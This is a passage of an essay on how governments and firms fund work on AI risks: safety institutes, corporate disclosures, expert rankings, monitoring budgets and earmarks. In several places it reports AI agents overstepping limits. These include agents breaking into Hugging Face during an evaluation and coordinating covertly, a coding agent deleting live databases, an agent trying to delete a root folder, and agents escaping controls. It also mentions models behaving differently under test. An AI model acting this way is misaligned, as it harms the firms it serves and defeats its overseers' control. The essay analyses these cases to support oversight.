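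Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the increase with security incidents that summer during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, which put pressure on governments to act. In the United States, the administration had proposed cutting about $707 million from CISA, the main civilian cyberdefence agency, as Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reported in April. By the end of July, after an unreleased OpenAI model had attacked another company, Republicans in Congress were trying to restore CISA's funding and staff, according to Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026). These incidents were new evidence as well as reminders, because an AI system breaking into a company on its own should change a sensible estimate of the risk.

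The request for CAISI does not fit this pattern, since it predates the summer. In January the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration then asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while proposing a 14% cut to funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole. Its stated reasons mostly concerned competition with foreign rivals. A government can evidently raise a budget for testing AI without a disaster prompting it if the testing also serves something the government already wants.

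CAISI may not get the money. Congress's instructions for the 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and CAISI "up to" $10 million of it, so NIST could have complied while spending less than that on CAISI. A draft bill would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), and in June a House committee advanced a measure to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But an authorization only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money separately. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the government is running on temporary funding until 11 December 2026, with the amounts for 2027 still unsettled.

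CAISI has other problems besides money. ABC News reports that it has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its research, and now answers informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Some people think being closer to the president could bring it more money, but critics fear officials will soften or hide its findings to please the industry. The risk officers at HBOS and Lehman faced a similar difficulty, since the executives who could give them influence were also the people they might have to oppose.

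### Safety, security and alignment

The 2025 renamings look like a move from uncertain dangers to ones officials can demonstrate. The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The British government gave similar examples, added fraud and child sexual abuse, and said its institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

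The institutes' work changed less than their names did. The British institute was already testing models for help with cyberattacks and weapons in 2024, when its name still included "safety". The latest American name is even weaker evidence of priorities, because it follows a government-wide campaign to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter for saying "AI" during a nationwide grounding of flights.

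Bias was the risk that most clearly lost out in the British change, even though it can often be measured, as with the hospital's skin cancer model. Its harm is spread over many people, and the subject had become politically divisive. Ministers seem to have dropped it because they thought handling it was not a security body's job.

Alignment is a better test because it is novel and hard to measure. The British institute increased funding for alignment after the renaming. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and acting as people intend. The fund started with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by early 2026, with contributions from companies, charities and other governments. A separate £5 million programme offers grants of up to £200,000. According to Government Technology's *New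 Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the programme covers both AI misuse and the protection of critical systems from failure.

The institute's security mandate did not stop it from funding alignment research. One likely reason is that its staff understand the problem and it had been promised several years of money, so they could choose research grants without first giving a minister an estimate of losses. But the sums are modest. The whole £27 million equals about 11% of the £240 million the institute was due to receive over four years, and outside partners paid part of it.

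Most of the new money announced in October 2026 is for dangers with better-known remedies. HM Treasury lists £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for cyberdefence. Because of concern about AI, the biosecurity money includes £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, conventional pandemic preparedness that health officials would have wanted anyway. Research on how AI will affect jobs, where the harm would be spread across the economy, gets £10 million a year.

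The Treasury says the institute's extra £120 million will support testing, research and technical standards. It does not say how much, if any, will go to alignment.

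## Which AI risks companies acknowledge and work on

Unlike governments, companies seldom publish even an outline of what they spend on AI risks, so researchers have looked for indirect signs of which risks concern them. They have counted the risks that companies mention in public documents, categorized the papers that company scientists publish, and interviewed the people who build AI products. None of these methods measures spending, since a company can spend nothing on a risk it mentions or spend heavily on one it doesn't.

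### What the largest companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues studied how large companies respond to AI risks, using a sample of the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company and any AI policies and sustainability reports they could find. A language model labelled the passages about AI using a list of 24 risks, and a human reviewer then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. Any public statement that recognized a risk as real or relevant counted as acknowledgment, even if the company described no response to it.

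The 100 largest companies acknowledged about three of the 24 risks on average, and 32% of them acknowledged none. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62% acknowledged none (95% confidence interval, 54% to 70%).

Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements. Of the top 100 companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination, 35% weapons and cyberattacks, 29% fraud and scams, 26% loss of privacy, and 25% the devaluation of human creativity, which includes harm that AI-generated work may do to artists and writers.

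Most of these are old problems that AI makes worse. A large bank already has lawyers who deal with discrimination and privacy, and staff who deal with fraud and hackers. That fits the idea that companies notice familiar risks first. Whether a risk can be measured seems to matter less. Companies can test for unequal performance, the risk that a system works less well for some groups of people, as the hospital could with its skin cancer model. Yet only 4% of the top 100 acknowledged it. Ten times as many acknowledged discrimination, a closely related risk with a long legal history.

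Few companies acknowledged diffuse risks. Only 6% of the top 100 companies acknowledged overreliance on AI, and 3% acknowledged inequality and unemployment. None acknowledged power centralization, the concentration of power among those who own or control advanced AI. Two companies mentioned misalignment, which is a novel risk rather than a diffuse one.

### How experts rank the same risks

To judge whether companies were naming the most serious risks, the researchers used a survey that some of them had run in late 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It was a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers.

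For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts had to assume that companies and governments would add no new AI-specific safeguards. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe on average and how many of the top 100 companies acknowledged each.

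| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at hacking | 3.49 | 21.5% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing to release AI at the expense of safety | 3.49 | 16.6% | 0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 35% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 16% |

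Across the whole list, excluding one risk with unreliable ratings, the rank correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16. A correlation of 1 would mean that companies always acknowledged more severe risks more, and −1 would mean that they always acknowledged them less. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data are consistent with a moderate tendency to acknowledge milder risks more or a weak tendency to acknowledge severe risks more, but not with a strong tendency to acknowledge severe risks more.

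Weapons and cyberattacks were the main exception, ranking near the top of both lists. Companies know cyberattacks better than anything else in the experts' top five, since most large companies already have a security budget.

However, the experts' ranking is not a very reliable benchmark. The average severities of the top five risks are so close that their order hardly matters. The probabilities also look high. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. According to the survey report, the risks are probably correlated, which would make the combined chance lower. A worldwide loss of $100 billion is also more plausible than it sounds, because some of these risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

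The experts knew about AI risks but had no track record as forecasters, and each rated only the risks they specialized in. Earlier research found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues.

Like a risk matrix, the ranking is a poor guide to spending because the researchers did not ask which safeguards work or what they cost.

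### Why companies leave out severe risks

The severity ratings describe harm to the world, while companies use annual reports mainly to inform investors about threats to the company. If AI concentrates power, the companies that own the best systems might benefit. A company that acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk might have to admit that its own haste endangers other people. Incentives explain companies' silence about these two risks at least as well as inattention does.

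Companies seem partly aware of which risks they are exposed to. The experts also rated each industry's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale. Among the top 100 companies, a company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point. Of the companies in industries extremely vulnerable to the devaluation of human creativity, 67% acknowledged that risk, compared with 17% in moderately vulnerable industries. But the relationship is modest, and companies in industries rated extremely vulnerable to a risk still didn't acknowledge it 77% of the time.

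Some companies may think a risk is someone else's responsibility. The experts gave deployers more responsibility for multi-agent risks than for any other risk on the list. These risks arise when several AI systems interact, for instance when an error in one spreads to the others. Only one of the 96 deployers in the top 100 acknowledged them. A deployer might reasonably expect each model's developer to make it safe, but the developer can't know which other systems the deployer will connect it to.

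AI developers have less excuse than other companies for overlooking misalignment, but they also rarely mentioned it. Of the 13 general-purpose developers in the top 100, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. Each company accounts for about eight percentage points, much less than the gap between the two figures.

The way Saeri and colleagues collected documents is a more serious problem. They sampled only listed companies, which excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They also left out model cards, where developers describe individual models and often report safety tests. A developer that discussed misalignment only in its model cards would count as not mentioning it. The 15% is therefore a fair measure of what these companies say about misalignment in general corporate documents, but it probably understates how much they discuss it overall.

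Labelling adds more uncertainty. When two people labelled the same passages, they both picked, on average, only about half to two-thirds of the risks that either of them picked. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone design a biological weapon could count under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks". If the researchers had merged those two categories, between 35% and 39% of the top 100 would have counted as acknowledging the combined risk, and one of the most striking gaps in the table would have disappeared.

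The researchers also looked for mitigations, meaning actions to reduce AI risks, and found them at 71 of the top 100 companies. Since 68 companies acknowledged any risk, at least three described a mitigation without acknowledging one. Companies rarely linked a mitigation to a particular risk, so their documents don't show whether the risks they name are the ones they work on.

### What American companies tell investors

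Listed companies in the United States must describe their most significant risks in an annual filing called a 10-K. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in the section on risks rose from 4% in filings for 2020 to 43% in filings for 2024, which was about seven times the share for 2022.

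Most of these companies had probably not suffered a serious loss from AI in the meantime, so a new risk can evidently get into corporate documents quickly without one. AI was in the news, but companies also had a legal reason to mention it, since adding a sentence to the risk section takes little effort and offers some protection. The Securities and Exchange Commission had repeatedly told companies to describe their AI risks more accurately, and shareholders had sued some for failing to warn them about such risks.

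What companies wrote about AI risk suggests that many did not think very hard about harm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read a sample from 50 companies and found that legal and competitive risks came up most often. Typical worries were uncertain regulation, intellectual property and the high cost of investing in AI. Cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI systems were getting more attention, but many of the statements were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing. In 2024 the average company wrote fewer than three distinct sentences about AI risk.

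About a quarter of all companies (26%) mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% mentioned it in the description but not as a risk. Some of the first group may fear what competitors or criminals will do with AI. Others may use AI in ways they consider too minor to describe, and they might overlook problems with those uses.

The 43% measures something different from the 38% of the largest 1,000 companies worldwide that acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks. If a retailer warns that rivals may adopt AI faster, its filing counts towards the 43%, although the warning matches none of the 24 risks. An insurer could truthfully write that its use of AI "may result in errors, litigation or reputational harm" without committing to do anything about it.

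### What AI companies research

Research papers are better evidence of effort than annual reports because they take months of work, and they give a very different picture. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, and left research on bias largely to the universities.

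Company researchers moved away from bias and towards alignment, even though bias is more familiar and easier to measure. This does not fit well with the claim that familiar, measurable risks displace novel ones. In companies' public statements, however, discrimination is near the top of the list of risks and misalignment is near the bottom. The two studies cover partly different companies, since the sample of listed firms did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

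One reason may be that alignment research also improves the product. Training a model to follow its users' intentions makes it safer in some respects and easier to sell. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. The people involved also differ. Lawyers and investor relations staff have a large say in an annual report and will think of discrimination law before misalignment, while scientists choose research topics with other scientists in mind.

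Published research on bias can fall without companies doing less about it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the early studies, companies tested for fairness mostly when someone took a personal interest or after public criticism. From 2023 on, many practitioners described established procedures and tools for it. Engineers can run these tests routinely without publishing papers about them. Research is about unsolved problems, so counting papers tends to make novel risks look better funded than they are.

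Most of the companies' research also didn't address the settings where people use AI. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for work on medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and several other areas where they thought the risks were high. Only about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with any of them. On misinformation, they counted 8 papers from companies and 53 from universities, after dividing the credit for papers with authors at several institutions.

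They attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives, since a company that published evidence of harm from its own product could lose customers or help people sue it. That is plausible, but universities had no such product to protect and still devoted only 6% of their papers to these areas. A lack of data may explain more of the universities' low share, because developers keep the records of how people use their systems and rarely let outside researchers see them. Either way, an insurer that wants to know how a claims system behaves with real customers will find less help in the research literature than a developer that wants to test a model in the laboratory.

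### The missing research on deskilling and addiction

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 for research on how AI affects its users' minds. It found 10 papers on threats to thinking or mental health. More than 2,000 papers that year dealt with AI safety, so these 10 made up at most one in 200 of them. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of ability that comes from leaving tasks to AI. Such concerns were also rare in the technical documents for seven families of models, including OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

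The search would have missed papers that used other words, and it left out psychology and medical journals, where researchers would be at least as likely to publish a study of addiction. The result is therefore better evidence about AI engineers than about science as a whole. Still, 10 papers is very few, and engineers are the people who decide how a chatbot behaves.

Deskilling is a diffuse risk, much like overreliance. No single conversation does visible damage, so a test of single answers will find nothing wrong. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why some risks get more work than others:

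- Companies have to obey the law, so they attend to what it covers.
- They profit from products that people find useful and trust.
- Some harms are easy to identify in a piece of text or an image.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress.
- Academic researchers follow the industry's lead.

They describe the list as "heavily based on our perception" and don't test it, so it is best read as informed conjecture.

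Their own counts fit the profit explanation better than the ease-of-detection explanation. Violent, sexual and illegal content came fourth of the five areas they compared, though it should be near the top if ease of detection decided what researchers study. The leading area was information hazards, mainly false answers, which they say are harder to identify. False answers drive customers away, so a profit motive would fit their lead. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because academics can't easily obtain data on some kinds of illegal content.

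It is also possible that deskilling and addiction deserve little research. In the expert survey, overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th out of 24 for severity, but eighth when the whole panel chose the three risks that concerned them most. The survey report suggests that the experts may have been thinking of harms that the severity scale did not capture well. Like a company's accounts, a scale based on deaths and financial losses will tend to underrate a slow loss of skill.

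### What product teams work on first

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different team, who were building AI agents. An agent carries out a task in several steps with limited supervision, using tools such as databases and other software. Each developer ranked five risks they considered relevant to their own product and explained the order.

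They mostly ranked threats to the product highest. In explaining their rankings, 14 talked about how well the agent did its job, 13 about whether people would want to use it, 12 about failures after release, and 11 about breaking regulations. They gave much less attention to wider effects on society, such as job losses.

Companies did notice one form of misalignment, because it showed up as a fault in the product. Eight developers worried that their agent would break the rules they had set for it, and one said that its constraints were "not really constraints". In another team, cybersecurity staff discovered that an agent was trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. Because staff responsible for a familiar risk caught a novel one, a security budget may help to control some AI risks, though it also competes with work on them for money.

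Risks that developers noticed did not always get fixed. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work that safeguards required, which continued after release because someone had to keep them up to date. Twelve said that safeguards made the agent less capable. Fifteen said they had limited ownership of a risk, often because it came from a component that another team had built. In one case, the other team's code had a security flaw that was "not a priority for them", so the developers had to work around it. If this happens between two teams at IBM, a deploying firm can expect at least as much trouble with a supplier.

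Some developers ranked a risk higher because they did not know how to control it, and lower if the fix looked simple. This contradicts the expectation that risks without a clear remedy will get lower priority. For example, one developer prioritized leaks of confidential company data partly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them.

However, developers can rank a risk highly in an interview without committing any resources to it. The same developer said that the team had too few engineers and had "prioritized other functionalities first". Lee and colleagues do not say whether the team postponed work on the leaks. A poorly understood risk may well move up a developer's list of concerns without any engineers being assigned to it.

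The interviews come from one company. All the developers had already worked on AI risks, so they were probably more aware of them than most developers. Each number is a count of the developers who raised a subject in conversation. If 22 developers mentioned engineering costs, the other 13 may still have thought safeguards were expensive.

### Staff, time and money

The review by Deng and colleagues suggests that the complaints at IBM are common. It covers 161 studies, published up to August 2025, on "responsible AI", a broad term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

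Responsible AI practitioners said that teams were understaffed and that companies assigned engineers to products first. Product teams usually set the schedule and budget, which sometimes left only enough time for a superficial check. Managers often resisted responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even fewer resources to spare than large technology companies. Some practitioners burned out, and others moved to work that had better support.

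Awareness of AI ethics grew over the same years. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they felt that their field had come to take the subject more seriously. Companies also created more specialist jobs. If inattention were the main problem, growing awareness should have relieved the shortages, but practitioners were still reporting them in 2024 and 2025. Awareness may have grown mainly among the people who do the work and less among those who control the money. Or senior managers may have understood the request but preferred to spend the money on products.

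These reports come from people with an interest in saying they need more resources, as almost any department would. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two of the 161 ran controlled experiments. Agreement among 120 studies makes it very likely that practitioners feel short of resources, but it can't show how much their companies spend or whether spending more would prevent enough harm to be worthwhile.

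In the review, practitioners often cited existing or expected regulation when they asked for support, much as security managers had done. Customer demands also helped persuade companies to pay. Privacy, which has the best-established laws, ranked first in each of four surveys that compared different concerns.

Regulated companies did not always provide the resources needed to comply. In finance, health care and recruitment, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already applied, some companies formally required fairness testing but seldom supported it systematically or assigned people with the right skills.

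### Do AI risks compete for attention?

Some critics argue that talk of existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Strauss and colleagues make a version of this argument about research. They argue that alignment and model testing grew out of worries about existential risk, and that these worries led researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger and neglect how companies sell it and people use it.

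Their data are consistent with this, but counting papers can't show why researchers chose their topics. They also blame commercial motives, and either cause could have produced the shift. The two kinds of work also overlap. Several papers they classed as alignment research are about how persuasive models are or about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and both are problems for people using chatbots today.

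Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe regardless of which headlines they read.

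This is good evidence that one worry does not simply push out another. It is weaker evidence about companies, because engineers' time is limited in a way that worry is not. In the expert survey, when experts rated risks one at a time, they gave most of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Setting a budget is more like choosing only three risks, and when the experts had to do that, just 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

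In the interviews, though, people inside companies mostly described safeguards competing with product development. The IBM developers said that safeguards had to compete with new features, deadlines and the agent's performance. They did not describe work on one AI risk taking engineers away from work on another. The practitioners in the wider review similarly compared their resources with those of product development. If that is the usual pattern, a company that cut its work on bias would not necessarily do more on alignment, because it might move the engineers to its next product instead.

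## Paying for alignment work in firms that deploy AI

The share of American companies with 250 or more employees that use AI rose from 33% in January to 42% in August 2026, according to US Census Bureau figures cited by Saeri and colleagues. Most firms that use AI buy it from another company. For these firms, alignment work means testing and monitoring whether an AI system does what the firm and its users intend in the setting where they use it, and correcting the system when it doesn't. Like the safeguards at IBM, this work has to compete with new features for engineers and money.

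### What a deploying firm can do

A deploying firm can test an AI agent on its own tasks before giving it real work. An insurer could give its claims agent a few hundred old claims, add some that contain forged documents or instructions to the agent hidden in the text, and see which it pays. The developer's tests are unlikely to cover this insurer's forms, rules and payment system.

The firm also decides what the agent may do. Lorica (2026) writes in the AI newsletter *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* that most of the weaknesses attackers exploited in recent incidents were ordinary, such as accounts with too much access and configuration mistakes. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted live databases at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. An agent without permission to delete live data can't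 do this unless it finds a way around the restriction.

Limits on permissions are attractive because a firm can work out their benefit without knowing how likely a failure is. For example, the insurer's AI system might cause a $100 million loss by paying false claims. If the system can pay out no more than $2 million a week without human review, and staff would notice the failure within two weeks, the insurer can lose at most $4 million. The cap reduces the potential loss by 96%, whether the yearly chance of failure is one in 1,000 or one in 20. The insurer still has to pay people to review claims beyond the cap, and the cap doesn't help customers whose valid claims the system rejects.

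Monitoring is harder because agents can act faster than a person can review their actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Lorica, investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 147 hours to read them all. Software therefore has to flag the actions that matter, and someone has to respond to the alerts, which Target failed to do.

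A deploying firm can also record near misses and report faults to the developer. Lauren Kornutick, a Gartner analyst quoted in TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), suggests that firms require independent assessments when they buy AI and ask whether they need the most advanced models for every task.

Only the developer can change what a model learns in training. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that, after the July break-in, OpenAI planned new training environments to teach its models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. A customer can block such messages, but the model may still obey any that get through.

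### The case for leaving alignment to developers

When a developer corrects a fault in a model, every customer benefits. If 1,000 firms each spent $400,000 a year watching for the same fault, they would spend $400 million on something the developer might fix for far less. The developer also has access to the model's internal workings and employs the engineers who understand them. A customer's tests, meanwhile, may go out of date whenever the developer updates the model. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

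The developer doesn't know what each customer will connect the model to. A misunderstanding that produces an odd sentence in a chatbot could empty an account if the model can make payments. Developers also struggle to control their own agents. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that, under current systems, AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm and escape. Researchers told her that better security controls alone would not prevent such incidents. This gives deployers reason not to rely entirely on developers or expect too much from their own controls.

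A sensible division is for developers to pay for research on training, and for deployers to pay for permissions, monitoring and tests on their own tasks. This division works less well for fault reports. Suppose a deployer spends $20,000 to document a fault properly, and the correction saves each of the developer's 1,000 customers $1,000. The report is worth $1 million in total but only $1,000 to the firm that writes it. Developers could solve this by paying for good reports, as many software companies do for security flaws.

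### A hypothetical budget

Suppose a firm is considering a privacy control and a system for monitoring its AI agents. The privacy control would halve an expected loss that the firm can estimate from past incidents. The monitoring would halve the chance of a $50 million loss that has never happened, and managers disagree about whether that chance is now 0.1% or 5% a year.

| Project | Yearly cost | Expected loss without it | Expected saving | Net result |
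|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy control | $200,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | +$100,000 |
| Agent monitoring, if the probability is 0.1% | $400,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | −$375,000 |
| Agent monitoring, if the probability is 5% | $400,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,250,000 | +$850,000 |

If the two probabilities are equally likely to be right, monitoring gains $237,500 on average, more than twice as much as the privacy control. But a firm that counts only documented losses will value the benefit of monitoring at zero and rank it last. This rule stops managers from inventing disasters to get funding, but it also treats losses nobody has seen as impossible.

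Monitoring would be worth buying even if managers thought the lower figure somewhat more likely. It breaks even when they give the 5% figure about a 31% chance of being right, and it beats the privacy control when they give it more than 39%.

A $50,000 pilot that showed which probability was right would be better still. Half the time, the firm would learn that the probability was 5%, buy the monitoring and gain $850,000. Otherwise it would skip the monitoring. The average gain would be $425,000, or $375,000 after paying for the pilot. The pilot is the best first step if managers put the chance that 5% is right between 6% and 87%, so two managers who disagree strongly about the danger could both vote for it.

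A real pilot would be less conclusive. If it gave the right answer less than about 78% of the time, the firm would do better to buy the monitoring immediately. Even a perfectly accurate pilot would have to finish within about four months to be worth the wait, assuming the costs and benefits of monitoring are spread evenly over the year.

In the pilot, managers also need to measure something that happens more often than a disaster, because a year without a disaster is weak evidence about a risk this rare.

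### Breaking the risk into steps

One way to find something measurable is to split the disaster into the events that would have to come before it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. Analysts choose a scenario and divide it into steps. They estimate the risk without AI, use indicators such as a model's test scores to judge how much AI changes each step, and then combine the estimates. In its simplest form, the risk is the number of times a chain of events begins, multiplied by the probability that it runs to the end and by the harm it would then do.

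Few losses have been recorded, so experts estimate many of the numbers. They give a range and a most likely value for each, and a computer simulation shows how uncertain the total is.

Murray and colleagues designed the method mainly for decisions about developing and releasing models, but a deploying firm could use the same calculation. Suppose its agent tries to exceed its authority ten times a year. An attempt leads to the $50 million loss only if the permissions fail to block it and the firm's existing checks then miss it.

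| | Attempts a year | Permissions fail | Checks miss it | Yearly probability of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic manager | 10 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Pessimistic manager | 10 | 10% | 5% | About 5% |

The managers now disagree about two things that a pilot can test. If engineers stage 200 forbidden actions, the optimist expects the permissions to let about two through, and the pessimist expects about 20.

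Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. An agent that can get around its permissions may also be good at avoiding detection. If the checks miss every attempt that gets past the permissions, the optimist's estimate rises from 0.1% to about 10%. UBS made a similar mistake when it relied on several checks that all depended on the same credit rating.

There is still little evidence that these models predict real losses. Murray and colleagues tested their method most extensively on cyberattacks that use AI, and they acknowledge that the shortage of recorded losses makes the method hard to validate. They hope to apply it to loss of control over AI systems, but they don't claim that it works for diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market, so it would probably be little use for overreliance on AI. Its main advantage for now may be that people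 can see exactly where they disagree and can later find out who was wrong.

### Recording near misses

Staged tests may not show how an agent behaves in real work, because some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Near misses occur during real work, and each time the software blocks an unauthorized payment, the firm gets evidence about the first column of the table at almost no cost.

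Aviation offers an encouraging precedent. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for American pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Decades of reports show that people will describe their own mistakes if doing so is reasonably safe, though the number of accidents the system has prevented is harder to determine.

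A firm can collect good records and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Ten blocked payments are some evidence that the limits work, but a manager, like the people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, could easily read them as proof. To encourage a more cautious reading, the record should also state how much money would have left the firm if the limit had failed.

Counts of near misses are also easy to misuse. If a department starts taking reporting seriously and its reports double, it will look twice as dangerous. If its manager's bonus depends on a low number, the number will probably fall without the agent becoming any safer. The firm could guard against this by staging a few incidents and checking how many the department reports.

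### Owners with access to the board

Somebody has to take these records to the people who control the money. KPMG's survey of senior business leaders suggests that many firms have such a person. *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of UK firms give a named executive responsibility for AI decisions and another 25% give it to the chief executive or executive committee. The combined figure is 64% in the UK and 54% elsewhere.

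Whoever is responsible for a firm's AI decisions also decides whether to use more AI. An executive whose bonus depends on how quickly the firm adopts AI is in a poor position to ask for money to slow adoption down. Evidence from banks favours having risk officers report to the board, though it is not conclusive. KPMG sells advice on AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The way firms record AI risks may make it less clear who is responsible for them. *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a 2025 Gartner survey of 225 senior risk and assurance leaders, 54% of whom said their organizations listed AI both as a separate entry in the risk register and within other entries. The share that listed it only as a separate entry fell from 36% in 2024 to 23%. Listing AI under fraud or privacy gives it access to existing budgets.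 But if an agent misbehaves in a way no existing entry covers, several people may share responsibility for it without any of them requesting the $400,000.

### Earmarks

An earmark reserves resources such as money or staff time for one purpose, so that the work doesn't have to compete with other projects every year. In the best-known AI example, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

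The pledge could mean very different amounts of computing power. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023. If it spread the promised 20 units evenly over four years, the team would get five a year. But if OpenAI's total grew to 300 units within a year, a team that expected 20% of the current total would ask for 60. Outsiders could not check either figure, and the executives who made the promise were free to break it.

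A firm that deploys AI can write a better earmark for alignment work by stating an amount in dollars or staff hours, naming someone who can spend it without further approval, and requiring the board's consent to cancel the earmark. The UK's AI Security Institute probably benefited from similar protection when it funded alignment research.

Protecting the budget for alignment work may be useful because spending on AI security seems vulnerable to cuts. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey of 750 IT decision-makers, commissioned by the security company Exabeam, in which AI was both the main reason security budgets were growing and the first item respondents would cut. But this AI spending seems to include tools that help security staff do their jobs, so the finding may not apply to work on controlling AI.

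Protected money can also go to weak projects, since nobody compares them with other uses of the money. A small earmark for pilots would limit the waste. The firm in the example could reserve $50,000 a year to investigate risks that have no loss record. Any $400,000 control that followed would compete for funding in the usual way.

### Disclosure

Governments could require firms to tell the public about their AI risks, in the hope that embarrassment or pressure from investors would lead them to spend more. Climate policy provides some evidence for this. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study of a UK rule that made listed companies publish their emissions in their annual reports. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

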